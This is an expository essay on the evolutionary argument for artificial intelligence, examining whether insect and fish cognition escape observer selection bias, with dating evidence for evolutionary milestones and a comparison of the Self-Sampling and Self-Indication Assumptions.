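# Why earlier evolutionary milestones may escape observer selection bias

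## The evolutionary argument for AI and the bias in it

Natural selection produced human intelligence through random mutation and unequal reproduction, without a plan. Several philosophers and technologists reason that if a process without foresight could produce a mind capable of science, the problem can't be impossibly difficult, and engineers, who do have foresight, should be able to solve it too. This is called the evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence (AI).

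The main problem with the evolutionary argument for AI is observer selection bias. Observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, because otherwise they wouldn't exist. Evolution's success on Earth may therefore be much weaker evidence than it seems. One proposed solution is to look at simpler results of evolution, such as the cognition of insects and fish, which appeared hundreds of millions of years before anyone existed to study evolution.

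### The argument and its premises

The roboticist Hans Moravec was making a version of the argument by 1976. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and Moravec thought existing minds should give us the same confidence about building artificial ones. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, boiled the reasoning down to two premises:

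1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution managed that, then we can produce AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and Chalmers counts even centuries as "before long". The conclusion holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Premise 2 is based on the reasoning that evolution produced human intelligence with no intelligence to guide it, so people, who can use theirs, should be much faster.

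Chalmers considered the objection that evolution may have needed a history too complex for us to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. In reply, he reworded both premises to refer to evolution producing intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". That makes premise 2 easier to accept, but a critic who thinks evolution depended on luck must now deny premise 1 instead. Chalmers found the reworded premise 1 plausible, but the rewording still leaves open how anyone could tell whether evolution had been lucky.

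Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give that question a premise of its own. After quoting Moravec's comparison with flight, they set out a longer form of the argument, which in slightly simplified wording runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building a machine equivalent is not extremely difficult for engineers.
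4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

They treat step 1 as well established and grant step 4. Step 3 depends on how engineers compare with evolution. In the lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats a success of evolution as an upper bound on a problem's difficulty. Evolution has huge populations and many generations, but it can only explore small improvements near what already exists. People can use theory and planning, and they have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are relatively hard for evolution. How far below the bound engineers can get will vary by problem, so step 3 needs some support from outside biology.

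Step 2, the non-hard premise, is the one that matters here. An upper bound is of little use if evolution reached the result by a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom also consider skipping the design work and rerunning evolution on computers, which depends just as much on the non-hard premise. If Earth was one lucky planet among a vast number of failures, programmers would have to simulate a vast number of planets to get one success.

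### Sonar and intelligence

Sonar evolved in bats and dolphins, which suggests that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. If it were, we would probably live on a planet without it. The same inference is suspect for human intelligence, because intelligent creatures will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was. Shulman describes a naive engineer who might miss this difference and conclude, because evolution produced both sonar and human intelligence along with photosynthesis and flight, that sonar and intelligence are about equally hard to produce.

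A small calculation makes the difference exact. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that we begin evenly divided between two hypotheses: sonar exists on 1% of planets with observers like us, or it exists on 100% of them. We then notice that Earth has it. Bayes's rule gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if sonar is common ÷ probability if sonar is rare)

The ratio in brackets is 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100. This raises the odds from 1:1 to 100:1, so we should now be about 99% confident that sonar is common.

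Put intelligence in the same formula. Suppose human-level intelligence evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with life. We notice that it evolved on Earth. If it evolves on 100% of them, everyone who does this sum will notice the same thing. If it evolves on 1% of them, everyone who does this sum lives on one of the lucky planets, and will again notice the same thing. The ratio is 1 ÷ 1, and the odds stay even. (Both sums treat us as a random draw from the observers who exist, a rule philosophers call the Self-Sampling Assumption; the rival Self-Indication Assumption favours easy intelligence from the outset.)

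This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places with observers can supply evidence. An observer here is a being that can ask how it came to exist, which means a member of a species with human-level intelligence. The effect removes one apparent reason to think that intelligence evolves easily, but it gives no reason to think that intelligence is hard to evolve. It leaves people with whatever view they held before they counted their own existence as evidence.

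Observer selection bias seems to weaken Moravec's comparison with flight. Our ancestors didn't have to fly for us to be able to ask about flight, so birds, bats and insects are fair evidence that flight isn't very hard for evolution, as bats are for sonar. Human intelligence isn't fair evidence about itself, because we couldn't ask the question without it. But as Shulman and Bostrom note, Moravec also put great weight on clever animals outside the human line, which is a better argument than our own existence.

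*Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) briefly states the general rule in terms of our ancestral line, the sequence of species from the first life to humans. Steps on that line had to happen on our planet for us to be here, so their occurrence can't show that they are probable elsewhere. We can argue that a step would probably happen on a random planet that had got that far only if the step is off the line, as the evolution of sonar in bats is.

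### How bad the luck could be

Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios to show how much the selection effect could conceal. The scenarios differ in evolutionary difficulty, which is how unlikely evolution is to produce a given ability on a planet that already has the prerequisites for it.

In the *Non-hard Intelligence* scenario, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours. There are many simple algorithms for intelligence, evolution finds them easily, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence.

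In the *Hard Intelligence* scenario, workable algorithms for intelligence are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution needs extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and does so on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life.

That last number is a 1 followed by a thousand zeros. The observable universe probably has no more than 10^24 planets, according to *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology*. Even if every one of them had life, the expected number with human-level intelligence under Hard Intelligence would be 10^24 ÷ 10^1000, or 10^-976. We could expect observers to exist only if the whole universe were vastly larger than the part we can see. Cosmologists take seriously the idea that it is infinite. In such a universe, some civilisations would exist even under Hard Intelligence. Each would find that evolution had produced its ancestors, and each could make the evolutionary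 argument and find it convincing, even though the non-hard premise would be false.

The two scenarios are extremes. If human-level intelligence arose on one life-bearing planet in a thousand, engineers would have little reason to despair. A rate of one in a trillion would be more worrying, particularly for anyone hoping to rerun evolution on a computer. We can't use our own existence to distinguish between these cases, or between the extremes, so the evidence has to come from some other part of the evolutionary record.

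### Milestones

Animal minds are one such part. A milestone (or waypoint) is a level of animal cognition below the human level, such as that of insects or fish, used as evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce.

"Insect-level cognition" means roughly what a honeybee can do with just under a million neurons. It learns which flowers are worth visiting, finds its way back to the hive, and adjusts its movements when the wind or the ground changes. "Fish-level cognition" means the same general kind of learning, navigation and flexible body control in fish. The terms describe sets of abilities and do not rank the animals.

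Controlling a body can count as cognition, since it is probably what neurons first evolved to do. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* describes neurons as specialised for fast coordination across a whole multicellular body, and links their origin to the evolution of dedicated cells for sensing and movement. Sponges have no neurons and live without that kind of coordination.

Some early fish were ancestors of humans, but insects are only our distant cousins. By the ancestry rule above, this difference ought to affect how much we can learn from each.

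### When it happened

Earth is about 4.54 billion years old. Many of the dates for later events depend on molecular clocks. Researchers count the genetic differences between living species and convert them into time, using fossils of known age to set the rate.

*The nature of the last universal common ancestor* uses this method to date the most recent ancestor of everything now alive to about 4.2 billion years ago. That ancestor was already a fairly complex microbe with around 2,600 proteins, so life must be older. Evidence in rocks that old is harder to read. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, urges researchers to allow for non-biological influences when they interpret possible traces of life.

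Complex cells, which have a nucleus and make up every animal and plant, took much longer to evolve. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025) found that an internal skeleton, a membrane system and a nucleus developed between 3.0 and 2.25 billion years ago. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion began living inside these cells about 2.2 billion years ago. The last common ancestor of all complex cells alive today lived 1.80 to 1.67 billion years ago.

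Researchers disagree about the dates for animals because they interpret missing fossils differently. A molecular clock needs a maximum age for a group, a time when it did not yet exist, and researchers get one from rocks that ought to preserve the group but don't. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* uses revised calibrations to date the common ancestor of the bilaterians, the two-sided animals that include insects and vertebrates, to 582–569 million years ago. Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, think such dates are too young. They compared China's Weng'an deposit, which is about 590 million years old and preserves microfossils very well, with a very similar deposit in Mongolia. Neither contains definite animal fossils, yet the Mongolian deposit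 formed 550 to 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. The absence of animals from Weng'an is therefore weak evidence that they had not yet evolved. Using older maximum ages, Durbin, Anttila and colleagues date the bilaterian ancestor to 705–667 million years ago.

The Mongolian comparison is a strong point because it shows the inference failing in a case where we know the answer. Durbin and colleagues admit that the older calibrations are also far from ideal, so the question is still open.

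Estimates of when the first nervous systems appeared also vary. *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* traces the first neurons to the common ancestor of bilaterians and cnidarians (the group that includes jellyfish and sea anemones), and dates their split to more than 650 million years ago. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* favours the late Ediacaran, which ended about 539 million years ago. There is less disagreement about what the common ancestor of insects and vertebrates was like. Shulman and Bostrom describe this ancestor, which we also share with octopuses, as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system.

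The earliest known fossil vertebrates are about 518 million years old, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The earliest known vertebrates had four eyes* describes them as jawless fish. *Four camera-type eyes in the earliest vertebrates from the Cambrian Period* reports what look like lenses and eye pigment in two species, and concludes that the animals could probably form images with four eyes. Evolution took between 50 and 190 million years to get from the worm to these fish, depending on which estimate of the bilaterian ancestor's age is right.

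*Extant thrips diverged in the early tertiary period* dates the origin of insects to about 479 million years ago and flight to by 406 million. The 479-million-year figure comes from a molecular clock by Misof and colleagues, as *Morpho-Molecular Discordance and Cryptic Diversity in Jumping Bristletails* notes. It has little fossil support and could easily change. Many insect clocks rely on a single fossil from Scotland, a pair of jaws just over 400 million years old that palaeontologists long regarded as the oldest insect. In *Morphology of the Devonian mandibulate arthropod Rhyniognatha*, Long, Edgecombe and colleagues (2026) re-examined it in three dimensions. They found none of the robust jaw joints typical of winged insects, and an internal head skeleton most like that of symphylans, small many-legged relatives of centipedes.

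These dates also mark when lineages appeared, not when their abilities did. Even a fossil that preserves an eye can't show that the animal could learn. The first fish may have been much less capable than modern fish, in which case fish-level cognition evolved after the first fish.

Shulman's most recent entries are primates, at 85–55 million years ago, and humans, at about 1 million years ago. The date for humans is a round number that falls between the first members of the genus *Homo* and the first members of our own species. The last ancestor we share with chimpanzees lived about 6 million years ago.

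| Event | Millions of years ago | Share of Earth's history already past |
|---|---|---|
| Earth forms | 4,540 | 0% |
| Last common ancestor of all living things | 4,200 | 7% |
| Last common ancestor of complex cells | 1,800–1,670 | 60–63% |
| First nervous systems | over 650, or as late as 540 | under 86%, or up to 88% |
| Common ancestor of insects and vertebrates | 705–667, or 582–569 | 84–85%, or 87% |
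| First known fish | 518 | 89% |
| First insects | 479 | 89% |
| First primates | 85–55 | 98–99% |
| Last ancestor shared with chimpanzees | 6 | 99.9% |
| Humans | 1 | over 99.9% |

Fish and insects thus appeared after more than 85% of Earth's history to date. This holds despite the uncertainties above, because the 85% mark falls about 680 million years ago, far earlier than any of the dates for fish or insects. If the first insects or the first capable fish appeared later than the table shows, the share would be even higher. These milestones are early only in comparison with humans. Evolution took some four billion years to produce fish and about half a billion more to produce humans.

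How late a milestone came in Earth's life depends on how long the planet stays habitable. The expanding Sun will evaporate the oceans in somewhat more than a billion years, and Shulman uses 1.1 billion. Shulman and Bostrom call a billion years an upper bound, since some other event could have made Earth uninhabitable sooner, especially for large animals. If 1.1 billion years remain, the first fish appeared about 71% of the way from Earth's formation to the end of its habitability, and humans about 80%.

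## The argument that insects and fish give less biased evidence

The revised evolutionary argument puts the cognition of insects and fish in the place of human intelligence. As a list of premises, it goes like this:

1. Insect-level and fish-level cognition evolved on Earth hundreds of millions of years before any observer existed.
2. Observer selection therefore distorts the evidence from insects and fish much less than it distorts the evidence from humans.
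3. So insects and fish are fair evidence that evolution can reach their level of cognition without extraordinary luck.
4. Most of the difficulty of producing human-level intelligence lies in reaching that level.
5. So human-level intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution to produce.

Premise 1 still holds even if the dates for capable fish and insects are off by a hundred million years. Step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4, because if the larger part of the difficulty is small, the whole can't be very large. Premise 4 makes a bold claim about how little separates a honeybee from a human, and facts about bees alone can't establish it. But the argument may fail earlier, at the inference marked by "therefore" in premise 2.

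A milestone could be better evidence than human intelligence is for any of three reasons: it may have come long before observers, observers may not have needed it, or evolution may have reached it more than once. These reasons are easy to confuse because all three seem to apply to insects, but only some apply to other milestones. Sonar in bats and dolphins is fairly recent, but no observer needed it and it evolved twice. The origin of life is the earliest milestone, but every observer needed it, and we know of only one success because everything now alive shares one ancestor.

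### Drawing a planet at random

Shulman tests such cases with a rule called "SSA-civs", under which you reason as if your planet were drawn at random from all planets with civilisations. This version of the Self-Sampling Assumption counts planets instead of individual observers. It excludes planets where evolution stalled at microbes or worms, however common they may be.

Suppose a milestone is either easy and evolves on every planet that has the prerequisites, or rare and evolves on 1% of them. We notice that it evolved on Earth. How strongly this favours "easy" depends on *r*, the chance of observers appearing on a planet without the milestone divided by the chance of them appearing on a planet with it. *r* is 1 if the milestone makes no difference to whether observers appear, and 0 if observers can't exist without it.

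Now imagine 10,000 planets and a rare milestone. Evolution reaches it on 100 of them and misses it on 9,900. If *r* is 1, observers turn up equally often in both groups, and only 1% of the planets with observers have the milestone. If *r* is 0, no observers appear on any of the 9,900, and 100% of the planets with observers have it. For a milestone that evolves on a share *m* of planets, the general formula is:

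share of observers' planets with the milestone = *m* ÷ (*m* + *r* × (1 − *m*))

If the milestone is easy, *m* is 1 and the share is always 100%. Dividing 100% by the share for a rare milestone gives the likelihood ratio used in Bayes's rule.

| *r* | Share of observers' planets with a rare milestone | Likelihood ratio for "easy" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (makes no difference) | 1% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 11 |
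| 0.01 | 50% | 2 |
| 0 (strictly necessary) | 100% | 1 |

The top row is sonar, with the same factor of 100 as before, and the bottom row is human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom describe only these two ends, but the rows in between matter too, because a milestone can greatly help observers evolve without being essential. If a milestone makes observers a hundred times more likely, the ratio is only 2, and seeing it on Earth is almost no evidence of how hard it was to evolve.

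### What an early date does

The formula doesn't include when a milestone evolved. If the milestone was necessary for observers, the chance of finding it in the past of a planet with observers is 1, and the likelihood ratio is also 1, whether it evolved four billion years ago or recently.

Observer selection can hide how improbable an event was, however early it happened. The origin of life is the earliest biological event, and it came about four billion years before any observer existed. Yet even if life begins on only one planet in a trillion trillion, every observer will find that it began on theirs. Shulman and Bostrom add that selection might also conceal the improbability of the Solar System's layout and even of the laws of physics, both of which are older than life.

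Observer selection removes planets without observers from the sample. The mistake probably comes from picturing the bias instead as an influence that observers have on their surroundings, which would fade as we look further back. The champion of a knockout tournament is certain to have won in the first round, even though that match was played weeks before anyone knew who the champion would be. We therefore can't learn from that win how hard the first round was. We would learn more from the other players' results.

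Dates are still useful in other ways. The gaps between milestones carry some information about how many improbable steps there were, which is the subject of the hard-steps model. Older milestones have also had more time to recur. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have wiped out all the other hominids and taken over the niche of dominant tool-user, so the first human-level species on a planet may prevent a second. Insects, octopuses and fish faced no comparable obstacle, and had hundreds of millions of years to develop before people could interfere. An old milestone therefore allows a fairer count of repeats. But because the evidence comes from the repeats, an old milestone that occurred only once is no more informative than a young one.

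So premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. If premise 2 is true, it must be because observers didn't need the milestone, or because evolution reached it again.

### Why insects and fish differ

Early fish were our ancestors. It is hard to see how a species anywhere could reach human-level intelligence without some ancestor, finned or not, that could learn, navigate and control its body about as well as a fish. For fish-level cognition on the ancestral line, *r* is therefore close to 0. The fact that our ancestors reached it is nearly worthless as evidence, and the early date doesn't change that.

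Insects are not our ancestors, and their brains developed after their lineage split from ours at our last common ancestor, a small worm. Our own evolution didn't require insects to become intelligent too. The value of *r* for insects may be slightly below 1, because early mammals ate insects and many flowering plants need them for pollination, so observers might be somewhat less likely to evolve on a planet without them. But even if *r* were as low as 0.1, the likelihood ratio would be about 11.

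A sceptic might answer that we should expect clever relatives on a planet that produced us, because offshoots of our line would inherit the results of its luck. This is right about chimpanzees, which branched off from an ancestor that was already an ape. Most of what they share with us is inherited, so it can't count as a second success. The objection is much less convincing for insects, because they branched off before there was much cognition to inherit. It still holds for whatever the worm-like ancestor we share with insects already had, including neurons, and comparing ourselves with insects can't reveal any luck in that ancestor's own evolution.

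How long ago two lineages separated therefore matters a great deal, and it complicates the verdict on fish. Most of the fish that biologists test in laboratories are ray-finned fish, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 400 million years ago. Abilities that these fish have gained since then did not evolve on our ancestral line, so they can count as evidence in the same way as those of insects. Observer selection undermines only the inference from our own fishlike ancestors.

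If the observers on Earth had descended from insects, they would have had to discount the insect brain, and fish would have been their fair evidence. Whichever lineage led to the observers had to reach roughly this level, so the useful evidence is that evolution, starting from a worm, also reached it in at least one other lineage.

### What repetition adds

A level of cognition that evolved outside our ancestral line is in effect also a repeat. Our ancestors had to pass through something like insect-level cognition, so the insects' version is a second instance of it. Sonar, by contrast, would have been fair evidence even if it had evolved only in bats, because none of our ancestors had to have it.

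A made-up example shows how strong the evidence from repeated evolution can be. Suppose that nine lineages besides our own descend from the worm, and that each independently has the same chance of reaching insect-level cognition. Success on our own line is certain, because we are here. If the chance is 1% per lineage, the probability that at least one of the other nine succeeds is about 9%. If the chance is 50%, the probability is 99.8%. Finding at least one extra success therefore favours the 50% hypothesis by a factor of about 12. Finding two or more favours it by a factor of nearly 300, because the probability of that is 98% if the chance per lineage is 50%, but only 0.3% if the chance is 1%.

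The number of lineages that had a real opportunity is unknown, and it matters. With a million of them, a one-in-a-million chance per lineage would be enough to make a repeat likely. That would still count as non-hard for someone asking whether a planet like Earth usually gets this far, even though nearly every lineage would fail. The assumption that the lineages are independent matters more. If the worm carried some rare feature that made good brains easy to evolve, all ten lineages would have inherited it, and their successes would be evidence of how easy the later steps were for animals that already had it.

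Octopuses, which descend from the same worm, are a more impressive case than insects. Shulman and Bostrom mention octopuses' memory, visual communication and tool use.

### How people have read the timetable

Early writers who used evolution's timetable to think about AI mostly took it at face value. Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) charts a timeline from the formation of amino acids 4 billion years ago, through the neuron at 1 billion and the vertebrates at 640 million, to computers. It argues that if something evolved naturally, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". This principle applies to anything that evolved, so it does not correct for the selection effect.

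But Moravec gave better evidence in the same essay, noting that vertebrates and molluscs developed large brains and good eyes independently. *Robots That Rove* (1984) compares whole groups of organisms. Octopuses, birds and mammals move around and show signs of intelligence, while large plants, sponges and clams stay in one place and show none. Moravec concluded that intelligence follows from mobility, because a moving animal keeps meeting situations that require new responses. Most of these groups are outside our ancestral line, so the comparison is largely free of observer selection. It is evidence about which conditions favour intelligence, but it doesn't show how often intelligence evolves on planets with mobile animals.

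The classic case for premise 4 comes from another roboticist, Rodney Brooks, in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish and insects, and then only about half a billion to get to people. Brooks inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can move about and sense its surroundings, since those abilities took far longer to evolve.

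Brooks's argument has a weakness unrelated to observer selection. For most of those three billion years there were no nervous systems, and evolution was producing complex cells and then animals, rather than the kind of movement and perception Brooks had in mind. If we count from the first neurons, evolution took perhaps 20 to 200 million years to get to fish and more than 500 million to get from fish to humans. By Brooks's own measure, the later stage then looks harder. The selection effect adds a second problem, because a stage may have taken far less time on a planet where observers eventually evolved than it usually would.

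*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec 2000), which puts numbers on the timetable, has the same problem. Worms living more than 570 million years ago had perhaps a few hundred neurons, the earliest vertebrates perhaps 100,000, small mammals of 220 million years ago up to several hundred million, and humans have about 100 billion. Moravec compared these figures with the memory of large computers, counting one bit per neuron. Computers had gained about as much in each decade as nervous systems had in each hundred million years, which made engineering ten million times faster. Moravec took the history of vertebrate nervous systems as a guide "with directions and distances" for building robots. If luck sped up evolution on Earth, those distances are too short. Moravec followed the largest nervous systems of each period, including those of dinosaurs, so the record isn't purely of our own ancestors,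 but it ends with humans and has to include the steps that made us possible.

Shulman was the first of these writers to correct for selection explicitly. In the lecture slides, Shulman observed that humans arose in a world that also has chimpanzees, dolphins, crows and octopuses, and that a random planet with a civilisation needn't have had any of them. Shulman concluded that this rules out a very improbable step much after the Cambrian on the way to these animals' level of intelligence, and added that their nervous systems all have a shared ancient origin. The argument depends on several lineages having reached that level, and the Cambrian date only marks when they separated.

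### Patel and Karpathy

The face-value reading reappeared in October 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel quoted the computer scientist Richard Sutton as saying that anyone who got to the squirrel would be most of the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person. Patel then suggested that evolution got to "squirrel intelligence right after the Cambrian explosion 600 million years ago", as soon as there was enough oxygen. He suggested that an algorithm that appeared so quickly might be quite simple, but allowed that the speed might have been an accident.

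The date given for squirrel-level cognition is much too early. The Cambrian began about 539 million years ago, and the vertebrates known from its early part are jawless fish. Squirrels are mammals, and on Moravec's timetable even the first small mammals lived only about 220 million years ago. That is more than 300 million years later, over half the time since the Cambrian began. Something like fish-level cognition may have appeared soon after the Cambrian explosion.

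Correcting the date weakens the claim about speed, but the argument would have a problem even if the original date were right. Humans and squirrels are both mammals, and our ancestors passed through something like a squirrel's level of intelligence on the way to ours. Observer selection guarantees that we will find this stage in our past. To avoid this bias, Patel would need squirrel-level minds in a lineage that separated from ours long before there were mammals.

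Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, had just said that intelligence felt like it should be "a fairly rare event", but told Patel that it is very hard to tell. Karpathy suggested two ways to make progress. One is to look for long delays. Bacteria and their relatives the archaea diversified their chemistry for two billion years without producing anything like an animal, which looks like a real bottleneck, and Karpathy didn't know of an equally clear one between animals and intelligence. The other is to count how many times intelligence has arisen. Ravens are extremely clever, with brain parts quite distinct from ours, which Karpathy took as a slight indication that intelligence arose more than once and might be less rare than it seems.

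Counting how many times a trait evolved independently is better than measuring delays on our own line. A long delay may suggest that a step was hard, but selection can distort how long delays last, and a short delay doesn't show that a step was easy. Ravens avoid this problem because no observer's existence depends on them. Calling the evidence from ravens "slight" may even understate it, since a second independent origin can shift the odds so much, though much depends on what ravens and humans both inherited from their last common ancestor.

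### Dividing the journey into four

Karpathy's search for bottlenecks suggests breaking up the question. The probability that a planet with life ends up with human-level intelligence is the product of four factors, each of which assumes that the previous stage has already succeeded:

P(human level, given life) = P(nervous systems) × P(insect or fish level) × P(crow or ape level) × P(human level)

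A product is small if any one of its factors is tiny. In the Hard Intelligence scenario, a single factor could account for the whole 1 in 10^1000 while the other three were close to 1. Different kinds of evidence bear on each factor.

| Factor | Evidence that could bear on it |
|---|---|
| Life to nervous systems | The timing of events, and direct study of how neurons work and arise. The brains of insects, octopuses and crows can't help if all of them inherited their neurons from one ancestor. |
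| Nervous systems to insect or fish level | Animals outside our ancestral line that started from a very simple nervous system, such as insects. |
| Insect or fish level to crow or ape level | Clever animals whose lines separated from ours before either was clever, such as crows and octopuses. |
| Crow or ape level to human level | Timing, and comparisons between human brains and those of other animals. No other lineage is known to have got this far. |

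The evidence from insects thus supports a claim about only one of the four factors. Shulman and Bostrom explain that this should still lower our credence that intelligence is very hard to evolve. That credence is the sum of our credences in all the particular ways it could be hard, so ruling out one of them lowers the total.

Suppose we assign a 10% probability to each of the four stages being the extremely hard one, and 60% to none of them being extremely hard. The probability that human-level intelligence is extremely hard to evolve is then 40%. If the evidence from insects rules out the second stage, we drop its 10% and rescale the rest, which lowers the total to 30 ÷ 90, or 33%. If crows and octopuses then rule out the third stage, it falls to 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. This is a substantial reduction, but much smaller than the likelihood ratio of 100 for sonar might suggest. Each remaining stage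 also becomes slightly more likely to be the hard one, rising from 10% to 12.5%.

Shulman's slides reach nearly the same conclusion without the numbers. If animals as clever as octopuses, crows and elephants evolve fairly easily from a flatworm-like ancestor, three possibilities remain. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily too. There may be a very improbable step between these animals and humans, which would belong to the last factor. Or the ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend into a good brain, and we see it because planets without such an ancestor have no observers.

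That last kind of luck belongs with the first factor, and it may matter less to engineers than to biologists. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman argued that if the freak event was the formation of cells or of brains, AI developers can skip it, because they already exist and are building on computers. The argument is more convincing for cells than for brains, because if the luck lay in some feature of early neurons that makes intelligence possible, and computer models of neurons leave that feature out, developers would still have to find it themselves.

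## How the answer depends on the rule of reasoning and on who counts as an observer

The calculations so far have used the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the actual observers in your reference class. They limited that class to observers with human-level intelligence. Both choices are controversial in anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from their own existence. Under the rival Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If SIA is correct, the evolution of human intelligence is strong evidence about how easily such intelligence evolves, and there is almost no selection bias for the evidence from insects and fish to avoid.

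### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom compare the two rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or talk to anyone else. You are one of these people and you know the set-up. How likely is heads before you learn your room number, and how likely is it once you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms?

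Under SSA, with everyone in the rooms as the reference class, you start with a 50% probability of heads, because your existence is not evidence about the coin. Finding that you are in one of the first ten rooms favors heads, because everyone is in those rooms after heads and only 1% of people are after tails. The likelihood ratio is 100, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

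Under SIA, the odds start at 100 to 1 in favour of tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people in your position. Heads therefore has a probability of 1/101, or about 1%. Learning your room number then favours heads by the same factor of 100, which brings the probability of heads back to 50%.

| | Heads, before you learn your room number | Heads, after you learn it is 10 or lower |
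|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |

The rules agree on how much you learn from your room number, but disagree on whether you had already learned something from existing. Shulman illustrates the appeal of SIA with a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one random number from the directory after heads or 100 after tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely. A defender of SSA can reply that the show picks from people who already exist, whereas God creates people who didn't exist before.

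### What SIA implies about evolution

Suppose we start by giving equal probability to Non-hard Intelligence, where most planets with life produce human-level intelligence, and Hard Intelligence, where only 1 in 10^1000 does. Under SSA, with human-level observers as the reference class, our existence leaves the odds even. Under SIA, Non-hard Intelligence becomes about 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because it predicts more planets with observers like us by that factor. Ordinary evidence can barely offset a factor that large. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if everything else we knew made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, a believer in SIA should still gladly risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting against it.

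SIA also removes the difference between necessary and unnecessary milestones. Suppose again that there are 10,000 planets, and that observers appear on a tenth of those that reach a given milestone. If the milestone is easy and evolves on every planet, 1,000 planets have observers who can find it in their planet's past. If it evolves on only 1% of planets, 10 do. SIA therefore favors the easy hypothesis by a factor of 100, whatever happens on the planets without the milestone. Sonar, the insect brain and our own fishlike ancestors would all be equally good evidence of how easy they were to evolve. But milestones would add little evidence that human intelligence is easy to evolve, because our existence would already have settled that.

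SIA supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, but only up to a point. It favours hypotheses that predict many observers who see what we see, and we see that our planet took about 4.5 billion years to produce us. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, most civilisations would appear early in their planet's life, and fewer would find a history like ours. Shulman and Bostrom think SIA may therefore favour an intermediate difficulty, where evolution usually needs several billion years and succeeds on many planets but not all.

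We also see no sign of aliens, though SIA leads us to expect a crowded universe. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes this as an apparent contradiction, unless civilisations are exposed to what it calls destructive infections. Shulman and Bostrom resolve the tension similarly, arguing that SIA favours explanations in which the obstacle comes after intelligence has evolved. Perhaps interstellar travel is practically impossible, or civilisations nearly always destroy themselves before achieving it. Such a universe can contain a great many observers who see no sign of one another. Even if we initially gave such explanations only a 0.1% chance, SIA would make them far more probable than the explanation that intelligence is rare.

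The possibility of computer simulations also limits how strongly SIA favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. If simulated brains can be conscious, advanced civilisations might run far more observers with our experiences than evolution ever produced. Under SIA, even a slight suspicion that we are simulated would then become near certainty. The number of simulated observers would depend on how much of the universe's computing resources civilisations had claimed. Once they had claimed most of those resources, making intelligence easier to evolve would add hardly any more observers. Intelligence could therefore be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system without SIA counting much against it, though this allowance is small compared with the thousand orders of magnitude considered earlier.

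### Reasons to doubt SIA

Many people will distrust such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Shulman and Bostrom give a more extreme example. If you assign any probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA raises that probability to 1 without any astronomical observations. A reader of Shulman and Bostrom replied that the problem is careless use of infinity, not SIA.

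The reply is somewhat persuasive, because SSA also has trouble with infinity. SSA depends on what share of observers are like you, and shares may not be well defined in an infinite collection. Standish (2008) illustrates this with whole numbers in *Ants are not Conscious*. Half of them seem to be even, but only a quarter seem to be even if you list three odd numbers for every even one.

SIA can also seem absurd in a finite universe. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) discusses a standard objection, the Presumptuous Philosopher. One cosmological theory predicts ten trillion intelligent species and another predicts ten, and the ordinary evidence is evenly balanced. A philosopher who uses SIA declares the first theory a trillion times more likely. When an experiment appears to refute it, the philosopher concludes that the experimenters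 made a mistake or committed fraud, since the chance of error or fraud is surely higher than one in a trillion.

Neal, a statistician, thinks we can draw no clear conclusion from this story if the theories imply universes of different sizes. If they imply the same size but different densities of intelligent species, Neal thinks the philosopher is right. Hard and Non-hard Intelligence differ in the density they imply, so this defence applies to the use of SIA that matters here.

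Both rules lead to paradoxes. According to *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, SIA can leave you certain that your probability for something will later move in a particular direction, which normally means you should have changed it already. Under SSA, your decisions can change the probability of past events. There is no agreement on which rule is right, so the milestone argument matters most to people who accept SSA or are unsure between the two.

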